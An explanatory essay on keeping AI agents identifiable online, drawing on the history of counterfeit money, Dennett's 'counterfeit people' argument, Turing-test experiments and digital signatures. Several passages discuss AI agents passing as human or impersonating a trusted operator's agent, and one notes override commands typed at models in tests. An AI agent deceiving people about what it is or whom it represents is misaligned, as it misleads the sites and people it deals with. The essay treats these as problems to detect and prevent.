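# Keeping AI agents identifiable online: what the history of counterfeiting suggests

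## What does it mean for an AI agent to be identifiable?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, towards a goal someone has set. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and controls its keys and accounts. Its user is the person on whose behalf it acts, who may also be the operator. An agent is identifiable if the website or person it deals with can find out that it is software and, where this matters, who is responsible for it. Most online services developed on the assumption that a logged-in customer is a person at a keyboard. Agents break that assumption, and the proposed fixes include better detection, signed identities, hidden marks in AI output, credentials for people and laws that require disclosure. People in this debate often draw a comparison with counterfeit money, which fits some of these fixes far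 better than others.

Suppose a woman asks the agent in her browser to replace her running shoes for no more than £90. The agent opens a shop's website, where she is already logged in, finds the shoes and pays with the card on file. The shop's server receives her cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning browser), her account name and the usual signals from her laptop. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing note for public services and established businesses, that to a service in this position the agent may look just like an ordinary customer.

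The shop might want to know whether a person or software is placing the order and, if it is software, which operator runs it, whom it acts for, and what that person allowed it to do. The shop can know one of these things without knowing the others. The login is evidence only of whose account this is, and Loosemore advises organisations to treat a valid session as evidence of control over an account, not as proof that a human acted. If the agent spends £140, the shop could be certain who the customer and the operator are and still not know that the agent had exceeded its instructions. To find that out, it would need a record of the delegation, meaning the user's permission for the agent to do certain things in her name.

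Which question matters depends on the business. A dating site mainly cares whether a user is a person or software, while a shoe shop may not care, as long as the payment is good and the customer does not dispute it later.

Even an agent's operator can be hard to identify. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the trained model, the agent that someone has configured on top of it, and the particular copy running at a given moment. Many operators can run the same model, and one configured agent can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, so a shop can infer almost nothing from the model's name about who is responsible for a purchase. Many agents also have no identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents one, while the rest run them on shared access keys or staff credentials.

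### Passing as human and borrowing a name

An agent can mislead the shop in two ways. It can pass as a human, either by lying or because nothing in the visit reveals that it is software. The woman's agent passes as a human without lying, and no one intends any harm. It is an undeclared agent, meaning one that does not tell the site it is software. An agent can also falsely claim to be a particular trusted agent, such as a large company's shopping assistant that the shop has decided to let in.

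On the ordinary web, it takes almost no effort to give a bot a false identity. With each request, browsers and bots normally send a user-agent string, a short line of text that gives the software's name and version. (The term is much older than AI agents; a "user agent" was originally just a browser or similar program.) Anyone who writes a bot can put any name in the string, so, like a handwritten name badge, it is useful when people are honest but doesn't prove identity.

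Only the borrowed name, where someone impersonates an operator's agent, is counterfeiting in the ordinary sense. A forged £20 note copies a particular issuer's product, and whoever spends it relies on the false belief that the Bank of England made it. Similarly, an impersonator copies a genuine agent and trades on the reputation of the operator behind it. As the issuer, the operator can build something into the genuine agent in advance that a copyist will struggle to reproduce.

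An AI agent that passes as human differs from a counterfeit product because no one issues human beings. A human shopper's clicks carry no mark of authenticity whose absence would expose the software. The agent is more like an uninvited guest at a large wedding. The hosts can study faces and ask questions, but they have nothing to check the guest against unless they sent out invitations beforehand. Proposals to certify people are roughly equivalent to sending those invitations.

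### Features, signatures and marks

An issuer-side feature is a property of the genuine article that is easy to check and hard to copy, such as the hologram on a banknote. Inspection means telling real from false by examining the item received, without help from any such feature, as a dealer does when judging from the brushwork whether Vermeer painted a picture. Inspection gets harder as imitators improve, and the inspector can't control how fast they improve. An issuer can at least introduce a new feature when the old one is failing.

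A digital signature is the closest thing data has to a hologram. The operator generates two linked numbers, a secret key that it keeps and a public key that it publishes. Its software uses a formula to compute a signature from each message and the secret key, and sends the signature with the message. The recipient uses the public key to check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the secret key produced that signature for exactly that message, so changing £90 to £900 makes it fail. Nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. Because the signature differs with every message, a thief can't copy it onto a different order the way a forger can trace an ink signature from one cheque to another.

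A valid signature shows only that someone holding the secret key signed the message. That person could be a thief who stole the key or a dishonest operator. The shop also needs a reliable way to learn whose public key it is using. Still, a stranger cannot simply write out a signature as they could a name badge, and some operators already sign their agents' web requests.

A mark can go on the genuine thing or on the imitation, and the choice affects what a deceiver must do and what a missing mark means. A hologram marks a genuine banknote. Its holder wants the hologram seen, a counterfeiter has to forge it, and a £20 note without one is bad. The orange tip on a toy gun marks an imitation, so a robber who wants to frighten a cashier only has to paint over it, and a gun without an orange tip may be real or a toy. Similarly, if a company signs everything its agents send, a shop can reject an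 unsigned visitor that claims to be one of them. But text without an AI watermark may come from a person or from a model whose watermark somebody removed.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized the comparison with counterfeit money. Dennett (2023) argued in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, that AI had for the first time let anybody make fake people who can pass for real online, and that governments should outlaw both making them and "passing along" the results, as they do with counterfeit money. His case rests on the claim that people treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person, a habit he thought almost impossible to resist, even for experts. He therefore expected inspection to fail. Even if it succeeded, he thought it would burden friends and relatives, who would have to probe one another with trick questions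 whenever they talked online.

Dennett proposed that AI companies put a near-indelible watermark into what their systems produce, and that the makers of phones, computers and televisions install software that interrupts any fake message with a warning. The law would punish anyone who disabled the watermark and would hold AI companies strictly liable for misuse, without proof of negligence or intent. Dennett wrote that he did not support capital punishment but would be reassured to know that executives risked life in prison.

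The model for the watermark was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that copiers and scanners recognise and refuse to reproduce. Here the comparison slips. A central bank prints EURion on genuine notes. Dennett's watermark would go on the fakes, where every fraudster has a reason to strip it or to use a model that never added it. He saw the danger, hence the penalties for removal, but then the criminal law is carrying most of the weight and the pattern rather little. (EURion is a slightly odd example even for money, because it obstructs copying machines and does nothing to help a shopkeeper check a note.)

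The analogy with counterfeiting also leaves unclear who is harmed. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on Dennett's draft, doubted that false money had done society much harm. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) argued that the injured party was the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to tax and pay, and that false money sometimes kept trade going where coin was scarce. He offers little evidence for this, but it is fair to ask the same question about agents. Tim Worstall, the first reader to comment on the post, distinguished coins of base metal, which cause a loss to whoever accepts them, from coins of good metal struck outside the royal mint, which deprive the king of his fee. Similarly, an agent that falsely uses a trusted operator's name might pay a shop in full and serve its user well. The shop would lose nothing on that sale, but the operator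 might lose a good deal.

Some philosophers suspected Dennett of inconsistency in calling convincing machines counterfeit people, since he had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them is useful. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, which seems right. Software could have beliefs in his sense and still deceive people about what it is.

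Gillian Tett applied the comparison to finance in a February 2024 *Financial Times* column, which the site Today in the Markets reposted as *Lessons from finance in the battle against deepfakes*. She wrote it the week news broke that fraudsters had used a faked video of a chief financial officer to get an employee in Hong Kong to transfer $25 million. Tett credited Dennett with the idea of counterfeit humans, and the historian Yuval Harari with the suggestion to study how governments had fought counterfeit money. Her main example was Benjamin Franklin, who pioneered new dyes and papers for American notes in the eighteenth century. These worked for a while, but by the nineteenth century between a third and a half of American notes in circulation were fake, according to a congressional estimate she cites. The Federal Reserve puts today's share worldwide below 0.01%. The Boston Fed credits better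 detection and cooperation between institutions and across borders; Tett suspected that clear laws and regular prosecutions also mattered.

She conceded that bots spread faster than banknotes and mostly harm individuals. Her leading cases, the finance chief, a Slovak politician and the singer Taylor Swift, are all imitations of particular people, unlike Dennett's invented strangers. Today in the Markets' text of the column does not mention this difference. The real finance chief could sign payment instructions with a key that the impostor lacks, so the remedy from money fits the Hong Kong fraud much better than it fits Dennett's strangers. Inspection did not help in that case. Marcus noted in *deepfaked shit is getting real* that the employee had been suspicious and fell for it anyway.

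### Can people tell?

For typed conversation, experiments have largely supported Dennett's pessimism. The usual design is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first results circulated in 2025), each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a model side by side, then tried to pick the human. Interrogators who were guessing would pick the model half the time. Over 1,023 games, they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture well. They picked it 36% of the time when it was told only to seem human. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

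Even when a later round extended the games to fifteen minutes, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. People who knew a lot about language models or frequently used chatbots did not do consistently better. Interrogators who typed nonsense, or commands meant to override the model's instructions, were right more often, but few tried this and most made small talk.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted in *Cultural Competence in Context* that judges would be able to identify a model in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. Judges put their own questions to a hidden person and to GPT-5.2, saw both answers together, and could take as long as they liked. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges, and were right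 in only two of them.

With only 36 games, the result is also consistent with judges being right nearly two times in three. The experimenters also helped the model by telling it to match the length of the human's answer. But a much larger project points the same way. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, with conversation as one of six tasks.

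In some settings, people can still tell AI from humans. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 models into three-minute group chats and found that the models only sometimes passed as human. Voice systems were less convincing than text systems. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), none of the speech systems tested passed, and the listeners most familiar with AI identified speakers correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar.

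The human judges in these experiments had an advantage over people online. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine and spent the whole conversation looking for it, but people don't read a stranger's message about a second-hand sofa that way. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) found that the commercial detector GPTZero was right 89.4% of the time on a selection of Jones and Bergen's transcripts, compared with 54.6% for the human judges. However, GPTZero works on prose, and an agent that clicks through a checkout produces hardly any.

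## How did money come to be hard to forge?

People first protected money by inspecting it. Around 400 BC, Greek forgers covered cheap metal with a thin layer of precious metal, and official testers responded by weighing coins and cutting into them to see the core, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *A Brief History of Currency Counterfeiting* (2019). Cutting into a coin shows whether it is a plated fake, but it is slow, needs an expert and spoils the coin. Issuers gradually began to rely instead on features they built into the money, most of which worked until copying methods improved.

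### From clipped coins to colour copiers

Some of the worst damage to early coinage came from clipping, in which people shaved silver from the edges of genuine coins, melted down the shavings and spent the coins at face value. In seventeenth-century England, coins fell to half their legal weight, and one in ten was counterfeit. To prevent clipping, the Royal Mint began using machines in the 1660s to strike properly round coins with milled edges. These had ridges or lettering around the rim, so a clipper could not take any silver without visibly damaging the pattern. But the old hand-struck coins stayed in use, and clippers worked on those instead. The government called in the old coins and reminted them in 1696.

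Almost the whole face value of a forged banknote is profit, because the paper is worth next to nothing. Merchants in Song China issued notes from the late tenth century, with complicated designs, special colours, seals and signatures on specially made paper. Forgery increased despite these features and the death penalty. The government took over in 1024 and issued notes that expired after two years, when holders could redeem them for a 3% fee. The policy was partly meant to keep worn notes out of use, since people can spot a fake more easily when the genuine notes are in good condition.

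From the 1730s Benjamin Franklin, who printed notes for several American colonies, made casts of real leaves and printed from them. The veins of a leaf are very fine, taper gradually and differ from one leaf to the next, so an engraver could not copy them convincingly. The Continental notes of the War of Independence carried leaf prints too, but the British forged Continental currency on a boat in New York harbour. A government at war can spend far more on forgery than a lone engraver can, and it doesn't need to make a profit.

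In the early nineteenth century, the American inventor Jacob Perkins promoted hardened steel printing plates in place of soft copper. Copper wore down and engravers had to recut it, so two genuine notes might differ. Steel lasted much longer, and printers could transfer one master engraving to many plates, which made intricate designs practical and kept the notes identical. A shopkeeper who knew the design could then suspect any note that differed from it.

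Shopkeepers often did not know what a genuine note looked like. In nineteenth-century Australia, so many private banks issued their own notes that the public could not keep track of them, and forgers altered cheap or worthless notes to look like valuable ones. In 1910 Australia barred its states from issuing notes and taxed banks' notes at 10%. But in 1921 the government's own note printer called the official designs "glorified jam labels" and asked for an engraved portrait. Later series usually had one. Portraits help because many people readily notice small changes in a human face, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), a study for the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing.

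Photography let forgers copy fine lines without being able to draw them. Early photographs recorded light and dark but not colour, so printers added coloured inks that a forger could not easily separate from the black in a photograph. The green ink on American "greenbacks" in the 1860s served this purpose.

Colour copiers, scanners and desktop printers undid that defence from the 1980s. The National Research Council pointed out that forgers no longer had to repeat the process used to make genuine notes, because cheap equipment could imitate the result. Digitally produced fakes grew from under 1% of American counterfeits in 1995 to about 40% in 2005.

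A scanner records how a flat surface looks in reflected light from one position, so issuers turned to features that look different when the lighting or viewing angle changes. A watermark or a thread inside the paper shows up when light passes through the note, and colour-shifting ink changes as the note tilts. A printer can reproduce either of the ink's colours but not the change between them. The Council did not expect these features to stop forgers permanently. It noted that forgers were already using craft supplies, car touch-up paint and nail polish to imitate the look and feel of a note.

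### Australia's ten-dollar note

Australia introduced decimal currency in 1966, with notes that the authorities believed would be very hard to forge. The notes had a metal thread inside the paper and were printed by intaglio, in which a press forces the paper into ink-filled grooves and leaves raised lines that people can feel. Forged ten-dollar notes began to appear in large numbers before the end of the year.

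The fakes had a visible flaw, since the horizontal lines on a building called the Times Bakery did not reach the building's vertical edge as they did on the genuine note. Many people accepted them anyway. Police estimated that A$1 million worth had gone into circulation, or several thousand fakes per million genuine notes. By 1974 the authorities had found only A$119,720 worth, just under 12,000 notes, and the Reserve Bank of Australia now considers the police estimate too high. The gang was caught after a shop assistant became suspicious of a note. One forger's sister-in-law had spent it at her corner store without knowing it was fake.

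The Reserve Bank then sponsored research at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that led to a ten-dollar note made of polymer, a plastic film. The note, issued in 1988, had a transparent window and an image that changed with the viewing angle. An ordinary colour copier could reproduce neither, and a forger first had to find a suitable film and a way to print on it. This fits the National Research Council's general advice that issuers should use materials and techniques that are not generally available, because anyone with the right materials, equipment and expertise can duplicate any banknote.

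Polymer notes, which Australia has printed since 1992, resisted counterfeiting for much longer than the 1966 design. Ball's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* dates the first polymer fake to 1997 and the first significant volumes to 2010. By 2015 the authorities were finding 26 counterfeits for every million genuine notes. The Reserve Bank responded with a second polymer series, which has a window running from top to bottom and holographic images that move as the note tilts. Ball cites an estimated cost of A$37 million for the upgrade. Recorded counterfeits were worth only A$1–2 million a year, but the bank was also trying to prevent a loss of confidence in cash.

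The redesign seems to have worked. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives a rate of 0.2 counterfeits per million notes for the new series in 2024/25, compared with 11 per million for the old one. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the redesign, since forgers can still copy the old notes. The bank's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022) provides better evidence because it attempts to separate the effect of the redesign from the effects of policing, lockdowns and the declining use of cash. According to a summary in the trade publication Currency News, each ten-percentage-point rise in the new series' share of fifty- and hundred-dollar notes reduced monthly detections by about 70, or 5%.

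In Australia, old polymer notes are now the weak point, much as hand-struck coins were in England. Copies of them made up over 98% of the counterfeits found there in 2024/25. Only a fifth of the hundred-dollar notes in circulation were new, so a copy of the old design attracted no suspicion. Britain withdrew its paper notes after introducing polymer, while the United States had never recalled an old design as of the National Research Council's 2006 study. Signatures for AI agents would have a similar problem as long as websites also accepted unsigned agents from the same operator.

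### Who each feature is for

Modern notes carry some security features for shoppers, who have a few seconds and no equipment; others for sorting machines, which can measure things people cannot see; and others for laboratories, which can spend hours on one note.

The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) recommends the "feel, look and tilt" method to the public. Raised ink, a watermark and a colour that shifts are useful because people can check them at a till. But people may check the wrong feature. In 2001 and 2002, the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing interviewed 1,423 people, including cashiers and bank tellers, about how they spotted fakes. Colour ranked first, although home printers reproduce it well. The National Research Council worried that a convincing colour would stop people from checking anything else. It also warned that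 people might notice none of the features on a crowded note, so an issuer can't simply keep adding more.

Machines can check features that a person would miss, such as inks with particular magnetic or infrared properties, and they apply the same test to every note. They also catch most fakes. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* reports that the cash industry finds the vast majority of British fakes when it sorts notes, and that a fake often leaves circulation after a single use. Detection at this stage is too late to help the shop that accepted the fake, but it keeps the note from circulating for years. Central banks help by testing machines, and many also lend counterfeits to the manufacturers.

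The issuer's laboratory makes the final decision on doubtful notes. Central banks keep some features secret for this check. Forgers are unlikely to copy a feature they don't know about, and they cannot test whether a fake would pass. The issuer can therefore still recognise a fake that is good enough to fool shopkeepers and commercial machines. In Australia, the laboratory's examiners also group fakes that seem to come from the same source, which helps the police.

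Few people can use a secret feature to check money. Putting the test in every shop's machine would give forgers thousands of chances to take one apart and learn the secret. Digital signatures avoid this problem because checking one requires only the public key.

None of these layers helps if a fraudster can get the genuine manufacturer to make the fakes. In the 1920s, the Portuguese forger Arthur Alves Reis used a forged contract and letters to convince the London printer Waterlow & Sons that the governor of the Bank of Portugal had authorised a secret print run. Waterlow, which had the official plates, printed 580,000 notes of 500 escudos with the same features as genuine notes. They were worth almost 1% of Portugal's annual output. An operator of AI agents would be in Waterlow's position if someone tricked its staff into signing requests from an impostor's agent.

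### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Issuers can also make copying equipment less useful to forgers by printing a pattern that it can detect. An example is the EURion constellation, which Dennett took as the model for his watermark. Its rings are about a millimetre across, and designers scatter them through the background or disguise them as part of the picture. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed the pattern in 2002 while experimenting with a colour copier that would not copy banknotes, and named it after the euro and Orion. The copier's software looks for groups of five rings with a particular spacing. It can recognise a group even if the note is at an angle, because the distances between the rings stay in proportion.

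Image-editing programs use a different system, called the Counterfeit Deterrence System. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which had 32 central banks and note-printing authorities as members in 2019, developed it and supplies it to hardware and software companies, which adopt it voluntarily. The system is closed software that checks whether an image shows a protected banknote. If it does, the program can refuse to open or print the image, and the company that makes the program doesn't have to know which features identified the note. Outside tests suggest that the system does not rely on the EURion rings.

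These blocks are aimed mainly at casual forgers. The National Research Council was particularly concerned about people who might make a few notes at home, because the police would struggle to find them. A block in ordinary equipment stops many of them with little inconvenience to anyone else. It does much less against a professional with a printing press or software that lacks the check. It is also hard to know how much counterfeiting the blocks prevent, because nobody records every failed attempt to copy a £20 note.

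Central banks are much less trusting of marks on imitations. Film companies use prop money, often marked "Movie" or "Prop", but the Bank of England warns that such notes may still count as counterfeit, whatever is printed on them. The copies it permits must be printed on one side only and be at least 25% larger or smaller than the real note. A dishonest holder can't easily change a note's size, but might hide a word or hope that nobody reads it. The Australian Border Force tells the public in *Counterfeit crackdown* (2026) to watch for notes marked "prop" or "for motion picture use only". That warning makes sense only if people sometimes accept such notes. This is a bad sign for Dennett's watermark, unless it is much harder to overlook than a printed word.

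### The forger's arithmetic

The principle behind all these features is economic. Checking must be cheap, because people have to do it millions of times a day, while copying should cost more than it earns. Suppose a forger spends *F* on equipment and *c* on making each note, and manages to spend a proportion *p* of them at face value *V*. Leaving aside the risk of prison, a run of *N* notes makes money if

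*N*(*pV* − *c*) > *F*.

If the equipment costs £50,000, each fake £20 note costs £1 and four in five are accepted, the forger makes an average of £15 per note and breaks even after about 3,300 notes. If a new printer does the same job for £500, the forger breaks even after 34. A security feature can help by raising the cost of equipment or materials, or by making people refuse more fakes. If nobody checks a feature, it only helps when the forger copies it anyway.

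The formula also shows why low-value notes are usually safer from forgery. Ball suggests that forgers leave Australia's smaller notes alone because the expected payoff does not justify the cost and the risk of jail. But forgers can make up for a small profit on each item by producing enough of them. Over roughly two decades, about 2–3% of Britain's £1 coins were fake, a rate far higher than is typical for banknotes. In March 2017 the authorities introduced a twelve-sided coin with new security features, and that October the round one stopped being legal tender.

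This reasoning does not deter a state that forges money as a weapon. During the Second World War, Germany copied British money well enough that the British authorities stopped issuing notes above £5, and the £20 note did not return until 1970.

The cost of forging a note also changes after its design is finished. Forgers once needed years of training and access to expensive presses, but digital equipment has removed much of that barrier. The Reserve Bank of Australia concludes that security features now stay effective for less time and that issuers have to redesign their money more often. Ideally, a replacement should enter circulation before forgers can copy the old design cheaply. Australia did not quite manage this with its first polymer series. Large numbers of fakes had appeared by 2010, but the new notes began to arrive only in 2016.

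### How much counterfeit money is there now?

The latest annual figures come from the European Central Bank, the Bank of England's *Banknote statistics* and the Reserve Bank of Australia's annual report for 2025.

| Currency | Period | Counterfeits found | Per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Euro | 2025 | 444,000 | 14 |
| Pound (Bank of England notes) | 2025 | 200,000 | about 41 |
| Australian dollar | 2024/25 | 7,870 | 3.9, expected to rise to 6 |

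The Australian rate was well below the country's 20-year average of just over 12, but it was still provisional because counterfeits take time to reach the Reserve Bank. The number of euro fakes fell by 20% in 2025, and most had no security features or only very poor imitations. The British count doubled from 99,000 in 2024, but was still far below the 747,000 of 2012. The Bank of England attributes the decline since 2019 to polymer, the withdrawal of paper notes, police work and the shift to electronic payments, so security features don't explain all of it.

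These rates compare the counterfeits found in a year with all the genuine notes in existence, including those that people keep at home or hold abroad and rarely spend. They therefore do not give the chance that the next note someone receives will be fake. They also leave out fakes that nobody reports. In a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, about 20% of people said they would keep or throw away a counterfeit they received.

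A counterfeiting rate can also be low despite a great deal of attempted forgery, because it may leave out seized notes. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Detected Australian counterfeits by denomination* excludes seized counterfeits, and *Surge in Australian Counterfeits from Asia* (Mitchell 2026) confirms that border seizures do not enter the official rate. The Australian Border Force made 700 detections in 2025–26, with a face value of A$6.06 million, up from 13 detections worth A$115,150 the year before. The fakes found in circulation in 2024–25 had a face value of just under A$600,000. Britain lists its bulk seizures separately, and in 2019 they came to 536,000 notes, more than the 455,000 counterfeits in the main count.

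The pound figure also covers only the Bank of England's notes. Banks in Scotland issue their own, and UK Finance's *Counterfeit notes* puts the rate for these at about 376 counterfeits per million notes in 2024, compared with roughly 21 for Bank of England notes. With 339 million Scottish notes in circulation, this implies about 127,000 fakes, more than the Bank of England received of its own notes, even though it has far more in circulation. Having several issuers with different designs may make notes harder to check, as in nineteenth-century Australia, but a few productive forgers could also explain much of the gap.

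A low counterfeiting rate also does not mean that payments in general are safe from fraud. Ball reports about A$650 million in losses from card and cheque fraud in Australia in 2017/18, when detected counterfeits were worth less than A$2 million. Even the best notes are still counterfeited. Australia's newest series is its hardest to copy, but the Reserve Bank found 118 fakes of it in 2024/25.

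## What did laws, police and banks add to hard-to-forge money?

A forger has to reckon with prison as well as the price of a printer. If *q* is the chance of conviction and *L* is the sum the forger would pay to avoid the punishment, a run of notes is worth printing only if

*N*(*pV* − *c*) > *F* + *qL*.

The forger with a £500 printer and an average profit of £15 a note broke even after 34 notes. Suppose the forger also faces a one-in-a-hundred chance of a punishment they would pay £100,000 to avoid. They then need 100 notes to break even, but only 40 if the chance is one in a thousand. A government that catches few forgers can try to compensate with a severe punishment, as England did for more than a century. But increasing the severity of the punishment (*L*) may reduce the chance that a forger is punished (*q*), because victims and jurors may not want to hang somebody over a £1 note.

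### Newton and the coiners

Clipping England's silver coins was treason, but people still did it. Isaac Newton became warden of the Royal Mint in 1696 and spent much of his first decade there collecting evidence against clippers and coiners. Most of the sworn statements he collected survive, according to the University of Oxford's *Newton at the Mint*. The Birmingham Post reports that he personally prosecuted 28 coiners.

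The best known was William Chaloner, whose counterfeits had a face value of £30,000. Newton's surviving case notes, *Chaloner's Case*, transcribed by The Newton Project, help explain how he lasted so long. Chaloner once escaped execution by betraying an accomplice. Another time, a man named Blackford, condemned for passing guineas that Chaloner had made, accused him of making thousands of them. The notes record that Chaloner kept out of the way until Blackford was dead. Chaloner was hanged in March 1699. People who pass false money are much easier to catch than people who make it, and investigators usually need the passers to find the makers.

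The effect of Newton's detective work is hard to judge because the government was replacing the old coins at the same time. Colonial Williamsburg credits the withdrawal of the hand-struck coins with ending clipping. The prosecutions may have done more against the casting and striking of false coins, which was still possible after the recoinage.

### The Bank of England and the gallows

In February 1797, as rumours of a French invasion led people to withdraw their gold, the British government stopped the Bank of England from exchanging its notes for gold. To keep money circulating, the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for the first time. They were poorly made and easy to copy, according to the London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007), and many of the people who used them had never handled paper money before. Forgers distributed the fake notes through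 networks that already dealt in counterfeit coins, mainly around Birmingham and in Lancashire.

Forging the Bank's notes had been a capital crime since 1697, and knowingly passing a forged one since 1725. The Bank brought the prosecutions itself, paying for lawyers, investigators and rewards. According to Hansard, the MP Sir James Mackintosh told the Commons in February 1818 that the Bank had prosecuted four times for forgery in the fourteen years before 1797 and 438 times in the fourteen years after. By 1821 the total was more than 2,000. If these counts are comparable, most of the prosecutions came after the Bank had been sending people to the gallows for more than a decade. Another MP had heard that 30,000 forged notes a year were coming back to the Bank.

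The Bank's solicitors worried about the number of hangings too, and drafted a law that created a lesser offence. From May 1801, knowingly possessing forged notes, or possessing instruments for making the Bank's paper, was punishable by fourteen years' transportation. The Bank used the law mainly for plea bargains, dropping the capital charge against people who had passed forged notes if they pleaded guilty to possession. Mary England, arrested in January 1814, accepted this offer. She spent nine months in Newgate prison with her four children before boarding a ship for New South Wales. When she wrote to say she was destitute, the Bank paid her 10s. 6d. a week until she left Newgate.

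Between 1804 and 1834, Old Bailey trials for forging or passing banknotes produced 126 death sentences and 565 sentences of transportation. The number of people executed across the country is less certain. The Bank of England's *Freshfields Prison Correspondence 1781-1840* puts it at over 300. That figure presumably comes from other records, because McGowen's *Managing the Gallows* (2007) found no count of executions in the Bank's archives. The Bank kept thorough statistics on prosecutions and trials, and McGowen suspects it left out executions to avoid supporting the charge that it decided who died.

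Mackintosh complained in 1821 that the power of mercy had passed from the Crown to the Bank of England. Other critics objected that most defendants were poor people who had passed a note or two, while the forgers went free. *Satan's 19th-Century Bank Note* (Roberts, 2017) describes a satirical pamphlet of 1820 with a woodcut of five men being executed and the devil sitting on the gallows. That year one of the Bank's agents warned its solicitors about a juror who would not convict in any Bank case. The solicitors later insisted that such reluctance to convict had made little difference to verdicts. In 1821 one of the Bank's legal advisers maintained that severe and certain punishment deterred forgery. He may have been right that there would otherwise have been even more of it, but the Bank had not brought it under control.

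The episode ended in 1821, when the Bank resumed gold payments and replaced its small notes with gold sovereigns. Over the next nine years, courts convicted fewer than a hundred people of offences involving the Bank's notes, and eight were executed. A change in the penalty cannot explain the fall in convictions, because note forgery remained a capital offence until 1832, according to The Victorian Web. The Bank also stopped prosecuting for possession in 1821. It revived the charge only when it briefly issued small notes again, bringing four cases in 1826 and one in 1829.

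This is strong evidence that harsh punishment did not make up for a weak note. It is weaker evidence that a better note would have solved the problem, since the Bank removed the note that forgers targeted instead of improving it. McGowen found that the Bank had made a few early improvements, which reduced forgery only temporarily, and resisted calls for a radical redesign. The Bank had some reason to be sceptical. It was close to adopting one of about 180 proposals for a note that nobody could copy, a design with precisely the same image printed on both sides, when one of its own printers reproduced the effect with two plates and a hinge.

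### Ten thousand kinds of banknote

The United States had a different problem before the Civil War. Many of its notes were beautifully engraved, but there were far too many kinds. The historian Stephen Mihm reports in Commonplace's *Accept No Imitations* that 1,562 banks were issuing notes with their own designs by 1860, and that more than 10,000 kinds were in circulation.

Forgers therefore seldom needed to copy a particular note. Dillistin's *Bank Note Reporters and Counterfeit Detectors* quotes an account from the period of nearly 4,000 fraudulent notes, of which only a little over 200 were engraved imitations of genuine ones. Most of the others had started as notes of failed banks. A forger could get these for almost nothing, erase the name and town, and print those of a sound bank instead. One $5 note from Tennessee, which showed soldiers sheltering behind cotton bales at the Battle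 of New Orleans, reappeared as a note of a bank in Cherry Valley, New York, a town with no connection to cotton or the battle. Anyone who checked the engraving on an altered note would have seen a professional engraver's work.

Merchants relied on "counterfeit detectors", periodicals that described known fakes and listed the discount at which each bank's notes traded. The first regular one appeared in about 1826. By 1853 a Chicago title charged from $1 a year for monthly issues to $4 for two issues a week. Frequent updates were worth paying for, and one publisher warned on its cover that an old copy would only mislead the reader. In Philadelphia in 1842, the geologist Charles Lyell offered several dollar notes as a deposit at a library. The woman at the counter searched a detector's long list of banks and said she believed his notes were as good as any others, but she still made him promise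 to take them back later and pay in cash.

Some merchants preferred a dirty note to a clean one. They also held notes up to the light to look for pinholes, because banks filed notes on pins and a hole suggested that a bank had once accepted the note. Dirt and pinholes were signs that other people had trusted the note, but they didn't show who had made it.

The publishers of detectors could also be corrupt. After the Litchfield Bank in Connecticut suspended business in 1858, an inquiry heard that it had paid $833.66 to publishers of detectors in New York to help its notes circulate. A year later, police in Cincinnati broke up a bogus bank in Indiana whose assets, apart from its own notes, included two shirts, a vest and two sections of a flute. Its supposed banker said his partners had paid $1,900 to get the notes a good quotation. Some publishers were honest, but shopkeepers could not easily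 tell which.

Policing alone did not stop counterfeiting either. From 1853, a group of New England banks paid rewards for convictions. By the 1860s, they paid $250 for an engraver and $25 for someone who passed false notes, and double if the notes imitated those of a member bank. The Association of Banks for the Suppression of Counterfeiting's *Thirteenth Annual Report of the Board of Managers* (1866) lists 593 people sentenced over thirteen years to a total of 1,849 years in prison. Yet Mihm cites an 1862 estimate that forgers had targeted all but 100 of 1,300 banknote issues.

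The federal government then changed both the currency and its policing within about four years. It began issuing its own notes, the greenbacks, in 1862, and from 1863 it chartered national banks to issue notes of a uniform design. In July 1865 it founded the Secret Service, mainly to suppress counterfeiting. A 10% tax on state banknotes took effect in July 1866. Dillistin writes that the tax forced most of the banks still issuing them to close or become national banks, after which the main need for detectors disappeared.

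Historians and economists credit different parts of this package. Uneasy Money's *Counterfeiting and American Monetary History* (2012) reports that the economist Ralph Hawtrey, in *Good and Bad Trade*, thought the main advantage of ending competition between note issuers was that it made false notes easier to identify. Mihm thinks the Secret Service had largely eradicated counterfeiting by the early twentieth century, but he also considers the small number of designs a great strength of modern American money. The reforms came so close together that we cannot tell from their dates which deserves the credit.

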